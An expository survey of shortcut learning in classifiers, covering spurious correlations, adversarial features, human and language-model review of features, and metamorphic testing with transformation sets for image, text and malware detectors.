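# Finding a classifier's shortcut features by listing the changes that leave a sample's class intact

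## Why accurate classifiers can rely on the wrong features

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label a photograph "cow" or "camel", or a piece of software "malicious" or "benign". Developers collect samples, label each with its correct class, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. They then measure its accuracy on a test set, a portion of the same collection that they kept out of training. High accuracy on the test set is the usual reason for trusting the classifier.

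A label gives a sample's class but not the reason for it, and many different rules can produce the same answers on the same samples. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have little control over which one the optimisation finds. A test set from the same source contains the same coincidences as the training set, so a rule that relies on them can score as well as one that uses the right features.

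In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or look at the position. All three also work on new pictures made the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between position and shape.

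The same thing happens outside toy problems. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) studied models that read a numerical summary of an optimisation problem and predict how likely one search algorithm is to beat another on it. Both algorithms in the main experiment use only the order of candidate solutions' scores, not the size of the differences. Stretching the scale of the scores while keeping their order therefore changes neither the algorithms' behaviour nor the right prediction. The model reached an R² of 0.85 on untouched test problems but only 0.23 on the stretched versions (R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions account for, with 1 as a perfect score). A rival model, restricted to features that stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 on both, so the ordinary test had favoured the model that relied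 on the wrong features. The result is unusually clear because the right answer provably stays the same, whereas with photographs or programs someone has to argue that it does.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A feature is any quantity computable from an input, such as the brightness of a pixel, the presence of a certain web address in an app, or a score for how furry an animal looks. A spurious correlation is an association in the data between a feature and a class that does not come from what makes a sample belong to that class. The correlation becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to make predictions.

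A spurious correlation is a shortcut only if the model relies on it, and a dataset can contain many that a given model ignores. Inspecting the data can therefore identify only possible shortcuts, and confirming them requires testing the model. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first collects the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data, then tests which of them the trained model relies on.

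*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations: world-induced and sampling-induced. A world-induced correlation exists whether or not anyone collects data. For example, mutations in the cancer-associated gene BRAF often occur in tumours that also show microsatellite instability, a form of genetic damage. A model trained to predict the mutation from microscope images can learn to detect the instability instead. Researchers at the University of Warwick examined more than 8,000 patient samples across four cancers and found that such models were substantially less accurate within subgroups, such as patients whose tumours all had the instability (Technology Networks, *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*).

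A sampling-induced correlation comes from how people assembled the dataset. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reproduced a common example in the detection of malicious Android apps. They combined 10,000 benign apps from Google's official store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google's store. With one standard set of features, the share of malicious apps that the classifier caught dropped from 96.4% to 84.6%. The address "play.google.com" was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app, so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because there were ten benign apps for every malicious one and a classifier that labelled every app benign would already score about 91%.

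The remedy for a spurious correlation depends on its origin. More careful data collection can remove the app-store correlation, but not the link between BRAF and microsatellite instability, which would remain even in a perfect sample of the world's tumours. That link is spurious only given a view about what the model is for.

Training does not by itself steer a model away from either kind. The standard objective is the average error over the training samples, which does not distinguish spurious attributes from relevant ones, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. If a spurious attribute is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn, the model will favour it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for one small case. The true rule is "exactly one of these two inputs is on", which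 no single straight line can express, and the data also contain a simple linear cue. As a two-layer network trains, the cue competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it, and it always does so when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) judge in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that scale has not eliminated shortcut learning. AI agents that choose among tools also learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), training paired factual questions, which call for a web search, with a particular formatting cue. When the experimenters later added the cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web instead of running the code the question called for.

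### Brittle features and the changes one permits

A brittle feature helps prediction on ordinary data, but an allowed transformation can alter it. An allowed transformation is a change to a sample that people hold to leave its true class as it was. The idea has its best-known formal version in work on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, considered two classes, coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and features scaled to have mean zero and variance one. They call a feature *f* useful if, for some ρ above zero,

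$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

Averaged over the data, in other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. They call it robustly useful if, for some γ above zero, it also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\,\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted changes to the sample *x*, and "inf" selects, for each sample, the permitted change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test by a clear margin but fails the second even when γ is zero, because the worst permitted changes turn that agreement into disagreement.

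Whether a feature counts as robust depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes. In the stars and moons example, with equal numbers of each, let *f* be +1 when the object sits on the stars' diagonal and −1 when it sits on the moons'. On the original pictures *f* always agrees with the label, so its usefulness is 1. If Δ includes moving the object, the worst move puts every object on the other class's diagonal. The average agreement between *f* and the label then drops to −1, and the feature is non-robust. If Δ includes only slight changes in brightness, *f* never changes and counts as perfectly robust, even though the data and the model are the same. Ilyas and colleagues took Δ to be small changes to pixels, and they say their features are non-robust "under a human-selected notion of similarity".

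Their experiments showed that such features carry real information. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, assigned each training image a target class, and added a tiny perturbation that made an existing classifier predict that class. They relabelled each image with its target class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. When the targets were random, a new classifier trained only on this set still got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and about 10% for guessing. Visible features can still give the classifier a little information about the correct class in that design, so a second version provides stronger evidence. It gave all images from the same original class the same new label, which made the visible features point consistently to the wrong answer, and the classifier still reached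 43.7%.

This does not show that every adversarial example exploits a brittle feature of the data, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that it does. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and argue for a different one. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can combine many small overlaps into one large error. In toy models, increasing the overlap made the networks more vulnerable, and training for robustness reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether robustness training reduced the overlap, and only through an indirect measure. If they are right, some changed predictions result from overlap inside the network rather than from any pattern in the data.

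Whatever the cause, the main defence is adversarial training: retraining a model on deliberately altered samples that fooled it, with their correct labels. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

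For each sample *x* with correct label *y*, the inner step searches all changes δ of size at most ε for the one that maximizes the loss 𝓛, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Random sampling, by contrast, would mostly find harmless changes. The outer step adjusts θ, the internal numbers of the model *h*, to minimize the average of these worst-case losses over the dataset *D*. In practice the two steps alternate, and the search is repeated on each retrained model.

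The bound ε serves the same purpose as Δ did before. For images, it is a reasonable approximation of "still looks the same", because the size of δ can measure, for example, the largest change to any one pixel. For other kinds of data, the bound often has no such meaning.

### Programs and the reports that detectors read

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as software, from the feature space, which contains the representations a model takes as input. A feature mapping converts each object into its representation.

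In their malware study, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran each Windows program for 150 seconds in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records what a program does. The sandbox produced a report whose summary lists, among other things, the files the program read, wrote and deleted, the system settings it touched, the commands it executed and the services it started. The classifier's input is this summary, not the program itself.

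It is easy to get a report from a program but hard to get a program from a report, and many conceivable reports could not come from any program. For example, if a report shows a program writing a file and then executing it, changing the file's name in only the first entry makes the report describe a run that could not have happened. A search for altered images can use calculus to work out which pixels to adjust, but Pierazzi and colleagues explain that the feature mapping for software usually can't be reversed or differentiated. A search for altered software samples therefore can't rely on calculus alone.

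The size of a change is a poor guide here as well. A program can look nothing like its earlier version and still do the same thing, and a report can gain thousands of entries while the program's purpose stays the same. The limit on changes is that the program must still work. The natural replacement for ε is therefore a transformation set, the full list of allowed transformations and their combinations, stated before testing begins. A model is invariant with respect to that set if its prediction stays the same under everything on the list. A model that relies on a specific file name lacks this invariance, because any other name could replace it.

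### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant?

This assumes that someone can tell which features have nothing to do with the class, and researchers disagree on how. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded why each one counted a correlation as spurious. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it. Many papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 used the textbook statistical criterion, that the correlation is not causal.

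The common grounds for calling a feature wrong often coincide. Bell and Wang discuss a model that was supposed to find pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to detect a metal token, which technicians at different hospitals place in slightly different positions. Relying on the token is wrong on all four grounds. The BRAF models are harder to judge. They detect microsatellite instability, which works as a substitute wherever the two conditions occur together. The models could therefore pass a test of whether the correlation holds on new data, but they would not be acceptable to a doctor choosing a drug for a patient who has only one of the conditions. Arp and colleagues accept that a spurious correlation in one setting can be a valid signal in another, and advise researchers to define the system's objective in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses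 a bird-sorting task as its running example. In that task, the water behind a duck is a distraction if the aim is to recognise kinds of bird, but the right evidence if the aim is to sort the pictures by habitat.

More mathematics does not settle which features are wrong, because each formal definition leaves something unspecified. "Fails on new data" requires someone to specify which new data, since no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. "Not causal" requires a causal model of the domain, which is seldom available. The definition by Ilyas and colleagues requires a choice of Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. A specialist could make these decisions by judging each feature a model turns out to use. Another approach is to write down beforehand what may change in a sample and let a search find the features that fail under those changes. A third is to infer the answer from the data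 with as little human judgement as possible. These approaches disagree about who, or what, should decide that a feature is irrelevant to the class.

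## The case for expert review of each feature

The argument for leaving this decision to a specialist is that a training set records how often a feature and a class occur together, but not why. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, give an example from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One feature inside the network they studied responds to mountains. The network reasonably uses it to recognise valleys and volcanoes, but also uses it as a shortcut to recognise skis, marmots and the Alpine ibex (a wild goat). Because the feature is the same in every case, separating the good uses from the bad takes someone who knows that a volcano is itself a mountain, while the mountain in a photograph of an ibex is only background.

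The strength of a feature's correlation with a label doesn't show whether the feature is a shortcut either. *UNMASK* gives an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in a standard collection of sentence pairs, meaning that the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. In two collections of film reviews, the average odds ratios between sentiment words and their labels are about 5. The weaker correlation is the spurious one, because a sentence can contain "never" without contradicting anything, whereas a sentiment classifier is supposed to use sentiment words.

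Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, conclude that human judges are necessary. They argue that a model learns from statistics alone and captures hardly anything about the world beyond its dataset and task. Telling a valid correlation from a spurious one may require knowledge of that wider world. In their method, software therefore finds candidate features and a person decides whether each one is a shortcut.

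The software is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers (10 or 32 in the experiments) and rebuilds the image from them. Ideally, each number captures one property, such as brightness or orientation. The method ranks the numbers by how much their distributions differ across the classes, and by how much weight a simple classifier gives them. For a high-ranking number, it takes an image, moves that number from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset while holding the others fixed, and draws the results. The judge identifies which property is changing across these pictures and decides whether it is relevant to the class.

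One of their datasets contained chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. During the pandemic, developers built hundreds of tools to diagnose the disease from such images, but none proved reliable enough for clinical use. The positive and negative X-rays often came from different sources, so a model could learn the differences between the sources. The number in the autoencoder's encoding that best separated the two classes encoded the patient's position. Patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner than the others, whose images had black background above and below the chest. A judge knows that the disease affects the lungs and that distance from the scanner is not a symptom. But the autoencoder had mixed position and lung appearance into one number, so the pictures showed both changing together, and the judge had to separate them by eye.

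Across six datasets, the judge needed to inspect only the three highest-ranking numbers to find the shortcut. Researchers already knew about the shortcuts in most of these datasets, so the result is weaker evidence that the method works on new data. The method did find a new shortcut in photographs of lemons sorted by quality, where the bad lemons tended to appear in close-up. The method examines a dataset rather than a trained classifier, so it finds only possible shortcuts.

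### How Salient ImageNet collected its verdicts

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) applied human judgement on a much larger scale, and to the features of a trained network. They call a feature core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it.

The network's second-to-last layer produces 2,048 numbers for each image, and each number counts as a feature. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of them, so a feature's importance is its average contribution to that sum. For class *i* and feature *j*,

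$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j}\ =\ \bar r_j(i)\; w_{i,j},$$

where the first factor is the average value of feature *j* over the training images that the network assigns to class *i*, and the second is the weight that connects the feature to the class. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features for each class. Earlier work had instead selected features that predict the model's mistakes, which misses any spurious feature that leads to right answers.

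Next, Singla and Feizi took the five images of the class that activated each feature most strongly and made a heatmap of each image to show which regions the feature responded to. They also altered each image to make the feature respond more strongly, which exaggerates whatever the feature detects. In one photograph of a cougar, the heatmap covered both the animal and some wires, and only the altered image made clear that the feature detected the wires. They used an adversarially trained network because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret.

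Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw these pictures next to a definition of the class, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs. They decided whether the feature focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each pair of class and feature. If at least three chose "separate object" or "background", the feature counted as spurious for that class.

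The first study covered 232 classes. Singla and colleagues then extended it to all 1,000.

| | Singla and Feizi | Singla and colleagues, combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Class-feature pairs | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Pairs judged core | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Pairs judged spurious | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with all five features spurious | 3 | 15 |

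Both studies then checked whether a feature kept its meaning beyond the five images the workers had seen. In the first, workers compared heatmaps from the top and bottom of a set of 65 images for each spurious feature. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), a majority saw the same thing in both. The extension used 260 images per pair and a stricter comparison, and the check succeeded for 96.48% of core features and 86.83% of spurious ones. These rates measure how consistently the heatmaps highlighted one thing, not how often the workers were right to call a feature core or spurious.

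Reviewers identified features that matter to ordinary classifiers. Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and tested a standard network on the altered images. For the class "drake", a male duck, the network was 95.4% accurate on clean images. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

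*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tests human judgments more directly, using a text classifier. The classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to use gender as a shortcut. The researchers inspected its internal features one at a time, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. The classifier then did as well as it did when they instead used gender labels to find and switch off the 55 features most responsible for detecting gender. This is good evidence for expert review, though it comes from a single task with a familiar kind of bias.

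### The price of a verdict and the features nobody sees

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) reports the cost of judging the 768 classes that the first study had left out. A group of 137 people completed about 140 tasks each at $0.10 a task, or roughly $8 an hour. In total, they made 19,200 judgements of about 45 seconds each, for $1,920. The cost was low because each class had only five candidates. At the same rate, judging all 2,048 features for all 1,000 classes would take more than ten million judgements and cost about a million dollars, for one network. Judging an entry in a malware report would also require an analyst, whereas most people can recognise a mountain in a photograph.

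Examining only five features per class probably misses many spurious ones. Workers found at least 19 spurious features at every importance rank, and more at ranks four and five than at the first three. Singla and Feizi therefore say that a thorough analysis may need more than five features per class. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not find every spurious feature.

Some features are never shown to the judge in a recognisable form. A heatmap shows where a feature responds, so it works poorly for a property with no particular location, such as a person's gender or race. Müller and colleagues made heatmaps for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with a known gender shortcut. The shortcut was visible in the autoencoder's series of pictures but not in the heatmaps, which highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, all sensible places to look. Better pictures can show some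 of what heatmaps miss. Wang and colleagues placed the images that activated a feature most beside those that activated it least, and found that a classifier of hair colour in the same collection may associate brown skin with brown hair.

Adversarial training creates another gap because it makes the network insensitive to the faint pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues showed to be useful for prediction, so those patterns never become candidates for review. Wang and colleagues argue that an analysis like theirs should leave out patterns that mean nothing to a person. That is reasonable for studying how models use backgrounds and nearby objects, but not for a security system, because an attacker can exploit those patterns too.

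Judges also misread heatmaps. When five workers considered the mountain feature for the Alpine ibex, three voted that it was spurious and two that it was core, so a single changed vote would have made the mountain a core feature. One worker who voted core wrote that the focus was on the animal's leg and head. Another worker, with the highest possible confidence, wrote that it was on the mountain behind the animal. They disagreed about what the heatmap showed, not about whether a mountain is part of an ibex.

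### Language models in place of the judge

Müller and colleagues' argument depends partly on models having little knowledge of the world. Language models have weakened that premise, since they can answer general questions about goats, mountains and lungs. Researchers have used them both to name candidate features and to judge whether a feature is relevant, but the evidence that they do this well is much stronger for naming.

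Attempts to automate the judging began with the methods above. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) took the procedure from *Sparse Feature Circuits* and used a language model to judge which internal features were unrelated to the task. *SAEBench* (2025) instead chose its features with a small model trained to detect the spurious attribute, such as gender. Checks by people and by a language model confirmed that the chosen features matched the intended concepts. The benchmark then left out the language-model judge because of its cost and potential biases. But training the small model requires someone to have already identified the spurious attribute.

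*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human judges of Salient ImageNet with automated steps. Its team included two researchers from that earlier project. GPT-4 lists objects and background elements that often appear with, say, a fire hydrant, then answers filtering questions, such as whether each item is part of a hydrant and whether it can exist without one. An object detector finds the images where each remaining cue is most and least visible, and the method measures how much more often a vision-language model recognises the hydrant when the cue is there. In one collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the strongest cue for their class was present and 67.6% when it was absent.

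People agreed with the object detector about whether a cue was present in 93% of images from that collection and 90% of those from ImageNet. When human labels replaced the detector's for 20 pairs of object and cue, the measured gaps barely changed (the correlation was 0.988). Both checks tested whether a cue was present, not whether people shared GPT-4's view that it was spurious, and they might not always share it. One example in the filtering instructions describes a railroad as inseparable from a train, which would exclude rails from the candidates, but rails would count as spurious under Singla and Feizi's definition because they are not part of a train.

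*UNMASK* offers a clearer test of whether a language model can judge which patterns are relevant to a task. One model is meant to propose patterns that recur in the text but are not logically necessary for the task. For film reviews, the patterns that survived the statistical filter were sentiment words, which are what the task measures. A later step exposed the mistake by rewriting each text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, then checking whether the classifier's prediction shifted. None of the sentiment words that the researchers could test had a significant effect.

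That later step still relies on a language model to confirm that rewriting has not changed the label. The model matched the majority human label on 80.3% of 1,350 sentence pairs from a collection chosen because people disagree about them. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. The audit result is the better guide to ordinary use, because the sentence pairs were deliberately hard.

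*DifFRACT* (2026) compares a vision-language model's ratings with those of humans in a study of image generators rather than classifiers. In four of five experiments, the model's ratings matched an individual rater's about as often as the raters' matched each other. In the fifth, which used altered pictures of baseball bats, the raters no longer recognised 114 stick-like objects as bats, but the model rated 53 of them as clear bats. The ratings differed on whether an object still belonged to its class, which is close to what a judge of features has to decide.

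Other recent systems leave people to judge relevance and automate only the search. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that guesses which visual attribute a model depends on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and revises it when the model's scores do not fit. Li and colleagues tested it on 130 models, each with a deliberately inserted dependence. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier systems, but it did worse on counterintuitive cases, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suspect that the expectations built into the agent's language model narrow its range of guesses. A human reviewer may have the same weakness. In a separate test on five models that responded to either of two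 attributes, the agent found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding one.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, have one model write captions for a set of images and another extract the things the captions mention. They then compare how often each thing appears in the images that a search model ranks highest with how often it appears in the whole set. A biased caption writer need not ruin the comparison. Suppose it mentions a thing with probability α when the thing is present and β when it is absent. The expected difference in frequency is then

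$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}\ =\ (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

so errors shrink the difference but do not reverse it, as long as α is larger than β. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for high-ranking images as for the rest, which could fail if the caption writer and the search model share a bias. In one test, a model searching for a "good" person favoured smiling faces. Parent and colleagues state that their method does not assess whether an association is harmful or relevant in context, and that it is no substitute for human judgement where the stakes are high.

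Some of these results come from older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may agree with people more often. That would answer the objection that machines lack knowledge, but Wang and colleagues also argue for human review because it lets the reviewer decide which cues the classifier should ignore. With the BRAF models, that decision depends on whether a doctor will use the prediction to choose a drug, which can't be determined from general medical knowledge.

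People can make such decisions without looking at every feature. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), they write a specification for each class, and a vision-language model compares it with explanations of the classifier's individual predictions. The method starts with the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the right features. People give their judgement once per class instead of once per feature. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also aim to reduce the human work with their list of allowed transformations.

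## The case for listing what may change

The report that a malware detector takes as input can contain hundreds of thousands of entries, and expert review would mean judging each entry the detector turns out to use. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues propose replacing those judgments with one general question: which realistic changes would leave a sample's class intact?

To list file names as something that may change, an analyst only needs to know that a malicious program does the same harm whatever its files are called. The entry covers every file name, including those nobody has looked at, and a search can then find the names on which the detector's predictions depend. Under expert review, the analyst has to discover that the detector relies on a particular name, then decide whether that name has anything to do with malice.

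Expert review relies on a short list of candidate features and on pictures that judges misread. Listing the transformations that leave a sample's class intact avoids both weaknesses, because a search only has to find a listed transformation that changes the prediction. However, the search can find only features that a listed transformation can alter.

### An older idea from software testing

Programmers have used the same reasoning on ordinary software since the 1990s. A software test normally compares a program's output with the correct answer, but for many programs nobody knows the correct answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, a route is hard to confirm as the shortest. But the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so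 a tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the tester has found a bug without knowing the correct route or its length.

The swap is valid only if every link has the same length in both directions. With one-way streets, a correct program can give two different distances. Chen and colleagues therefore say that their method generally requires knowledge of the problem. The tester uses that knowledge to state a rule about pairs of inputs, which is often much easier than working out the correct answer for either input.

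Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For a program *h* and inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{in}}(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal{R}_{\text{out}}\big(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_n)\big).$$

In the route example, the relation between the inputs is "same network, endpoints swapped", and the relation between the outputs is "same distance".

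Correct answers are also scarce for classifiers, because labels cost money. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) traces the use of metamorphic relations on learned models to a 2008 paper, which proposed them without an evaluation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted them for language processing as invariance tests, which change an input in a way that should leave its label alone and check that the prediction stays the same. These tests don't need labeled data. For example, the team swapped place names in unlabeled tweets to airlines, such as "San Jose" for "Denver", and gave both versions to programs that rate a text as positive, negative or neutral. Commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 7.0% and 20.8% of these tests.

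Metamorphic relations can also require the output to change. Ribeiro and colleagues added insults to tweets and checked that the rating did not become more positive. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. The most common requirement was an equivalent output, followed by a different output. A transformation set uses only relations that require the same output.

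Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explain what such a test measures in causal terms. Suppose a classifier predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes collected at several hospitals. The condition is more common at some hospitals than at others, and each hospital has its own style of writing, so the style helps to predict the diagnosis. Let *X*(*z*) be the note that would exist if the same patient, with the same diagnosis, had gone to hospital *z*. A classifier that ignores the style satisfies

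$$h\big(X(z)\big)=h\big(X(z')\big)\quad\text{for all hospitals } z,\,z'.$$

Nobody can observe the same patient's notes from every hospital, so a tester has to construct the alternative versions using allowed transformations. Each transformation produces the sample as it would have been if something irrelevant to its class had been different.

### The formal test and two flip rates

Let *x* be a sample, *y*(*x*) its true class and *h*(*x*) the class that the classifier predicts. For software, *h* includes the step that turns a program into a report. The transformation set 𝒯 contains every allowed transformation and every combination of them, including the one that changes nothing. The reachable variants of *x* are

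$$V(x)=\{\,T(x)\;:\;T\in\mathcal{T}\,\}.$$

The list is valid for *x* if every variant keeps the true class:

$$y(x')=y(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in V(x).$$

The classifier fails the test on *x* if some variant changes the prediction:

$$\text{there is an } x'\in V(x)\ \text{ such that }\ h(x')\neq h(x).$$

If the list is valid and the classifier fails the test, it has assigned different classes to two samples of the same class, so at least one of its classifications is wrong. If it classified the original sample *x* correctly, the error is on the variant. Passing the test doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, because a detector that flags every program also passes, so developers still have to measure accuracy.

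The list of allowed changes can differ between classes. Adding behaviour to a malicious program leaves it malicious, because it still does the same harm. The list for harmless programs can't allow every addition, because the added behaviour could itself be harmful.

Combinations matter because several changes together can fool a classifier even when each fails alone. The number of combinations grows quickly with their length, so researchers often cap that length. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) considers sequences of *k* transformations and measures the classifier's loss on the most damaging sequence.

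There are two ways to summarise the results over many samples. Let *D* be the distribution of samples that the classifier gets right, and let *Q* be a rule for choosing transformations at random. The average flip rate *A* and the worst-case flip rate *W* are

$$A=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\ \Pr_{T\sim Q}\big[h(T(x))\neq h(x)\big],$$

$$W=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{some } T\in\mathcal{T}\text{ gives } h(T(x))\neq h(x)\big].$$

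The average rate *A* is the chance that a random change alters the prediction, and the worst-case rate *W* is the share of samples for which at least one allowed change does. *W* is never smaller than *A* and can be far larger. If each sample has 1,000 equally likely variants and exactly one changes the prediction, *A* is 0.1% and *W* is 100%. *A* is the better guide to accidental changes if *Q* matches how often they occur. *W* is the right measure when an opponent chooses the changes. It is also right for finding shortcuts, because one variant is enough to expose a feature that the classifier should not need.

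Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how far apart the two can be. Their list allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. They tested ordinary image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their exhaustive search tried every combination of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 variants of each image. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

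| Change applied to each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random change | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Change found by following the slope of the loss | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst change found by exhaustive search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

For the digits, these accuracies imply an average flip rate of 5% to 6% and a worst-case rate of about 74%. The exhaustive search left accuracy at 89.80% with shifts alone and 70.98% with rotations alone, so much of the worst-case drop in accuracy comes from combining the two.

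The choice of search matters as much as the list. Following the slope of the loss works well for small pixel changes, but for rotations and shifts it did worse than ten random guesses on all three collections, because it got stuck at changes that were only slightly harmful. Someone who used only that search on CIFAR-10 would have concluded that the classifier withstood rotations and shifts on 63% of images, when the true figure was below 3%. The attack success rate of any actual search is therefore only a lower bound on *W*.

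Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a detector withstands attack with probability *p* exactly when the best possible search strategy succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. The theorem gives a guarantee only if the search used is the best possible one, and a failed search does not show that no better search exists.

### Four constraints on the list

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that researchers should state before searching for altered versions of real objects. They wrote the constraints to describe attacks, but anyone who writes a transformation set has to make the same decisions.

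The available transformations are the changes that someone can make. An image editor can set a pixel only to a whole number from 0 to 255. Someone with a finished program but not its source code can usually add behaviour more easily than remove it.

A variant preserves semantics if it keeps whatever meaning or function matters. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues count a variant as equivalent to the original if both give the same results on every test in a set. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to check rewritten code, and the rewriting still changed how often current AI agents succeeded at finding vulnerabilities.

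A variant is plausible if it would look like a genuine member of its kind to someone inspecting it. Source code, for example, should look as if a person wrote it. Pierazzi and colleagues say this is often hard to check automatically and may need human judges. Using judges brings people back into the process, but they inspect finished samples rather than the features inside a model.

A variant *x*′ satisfies the constraint of robustness to preprocessing if *P*(*x*′) = *x*′ for every step *P* that the system applies before classification, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code. A change that such a step undoes never reaches the classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the properties affected by preprocessing are often the fragile, spurious ones. They cite an earlier search for variants of malicious PDF files, which showed that a classifier relied heavily on whether a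 file contained font objects. The classifier's developers can remove that signal from every file before classification.

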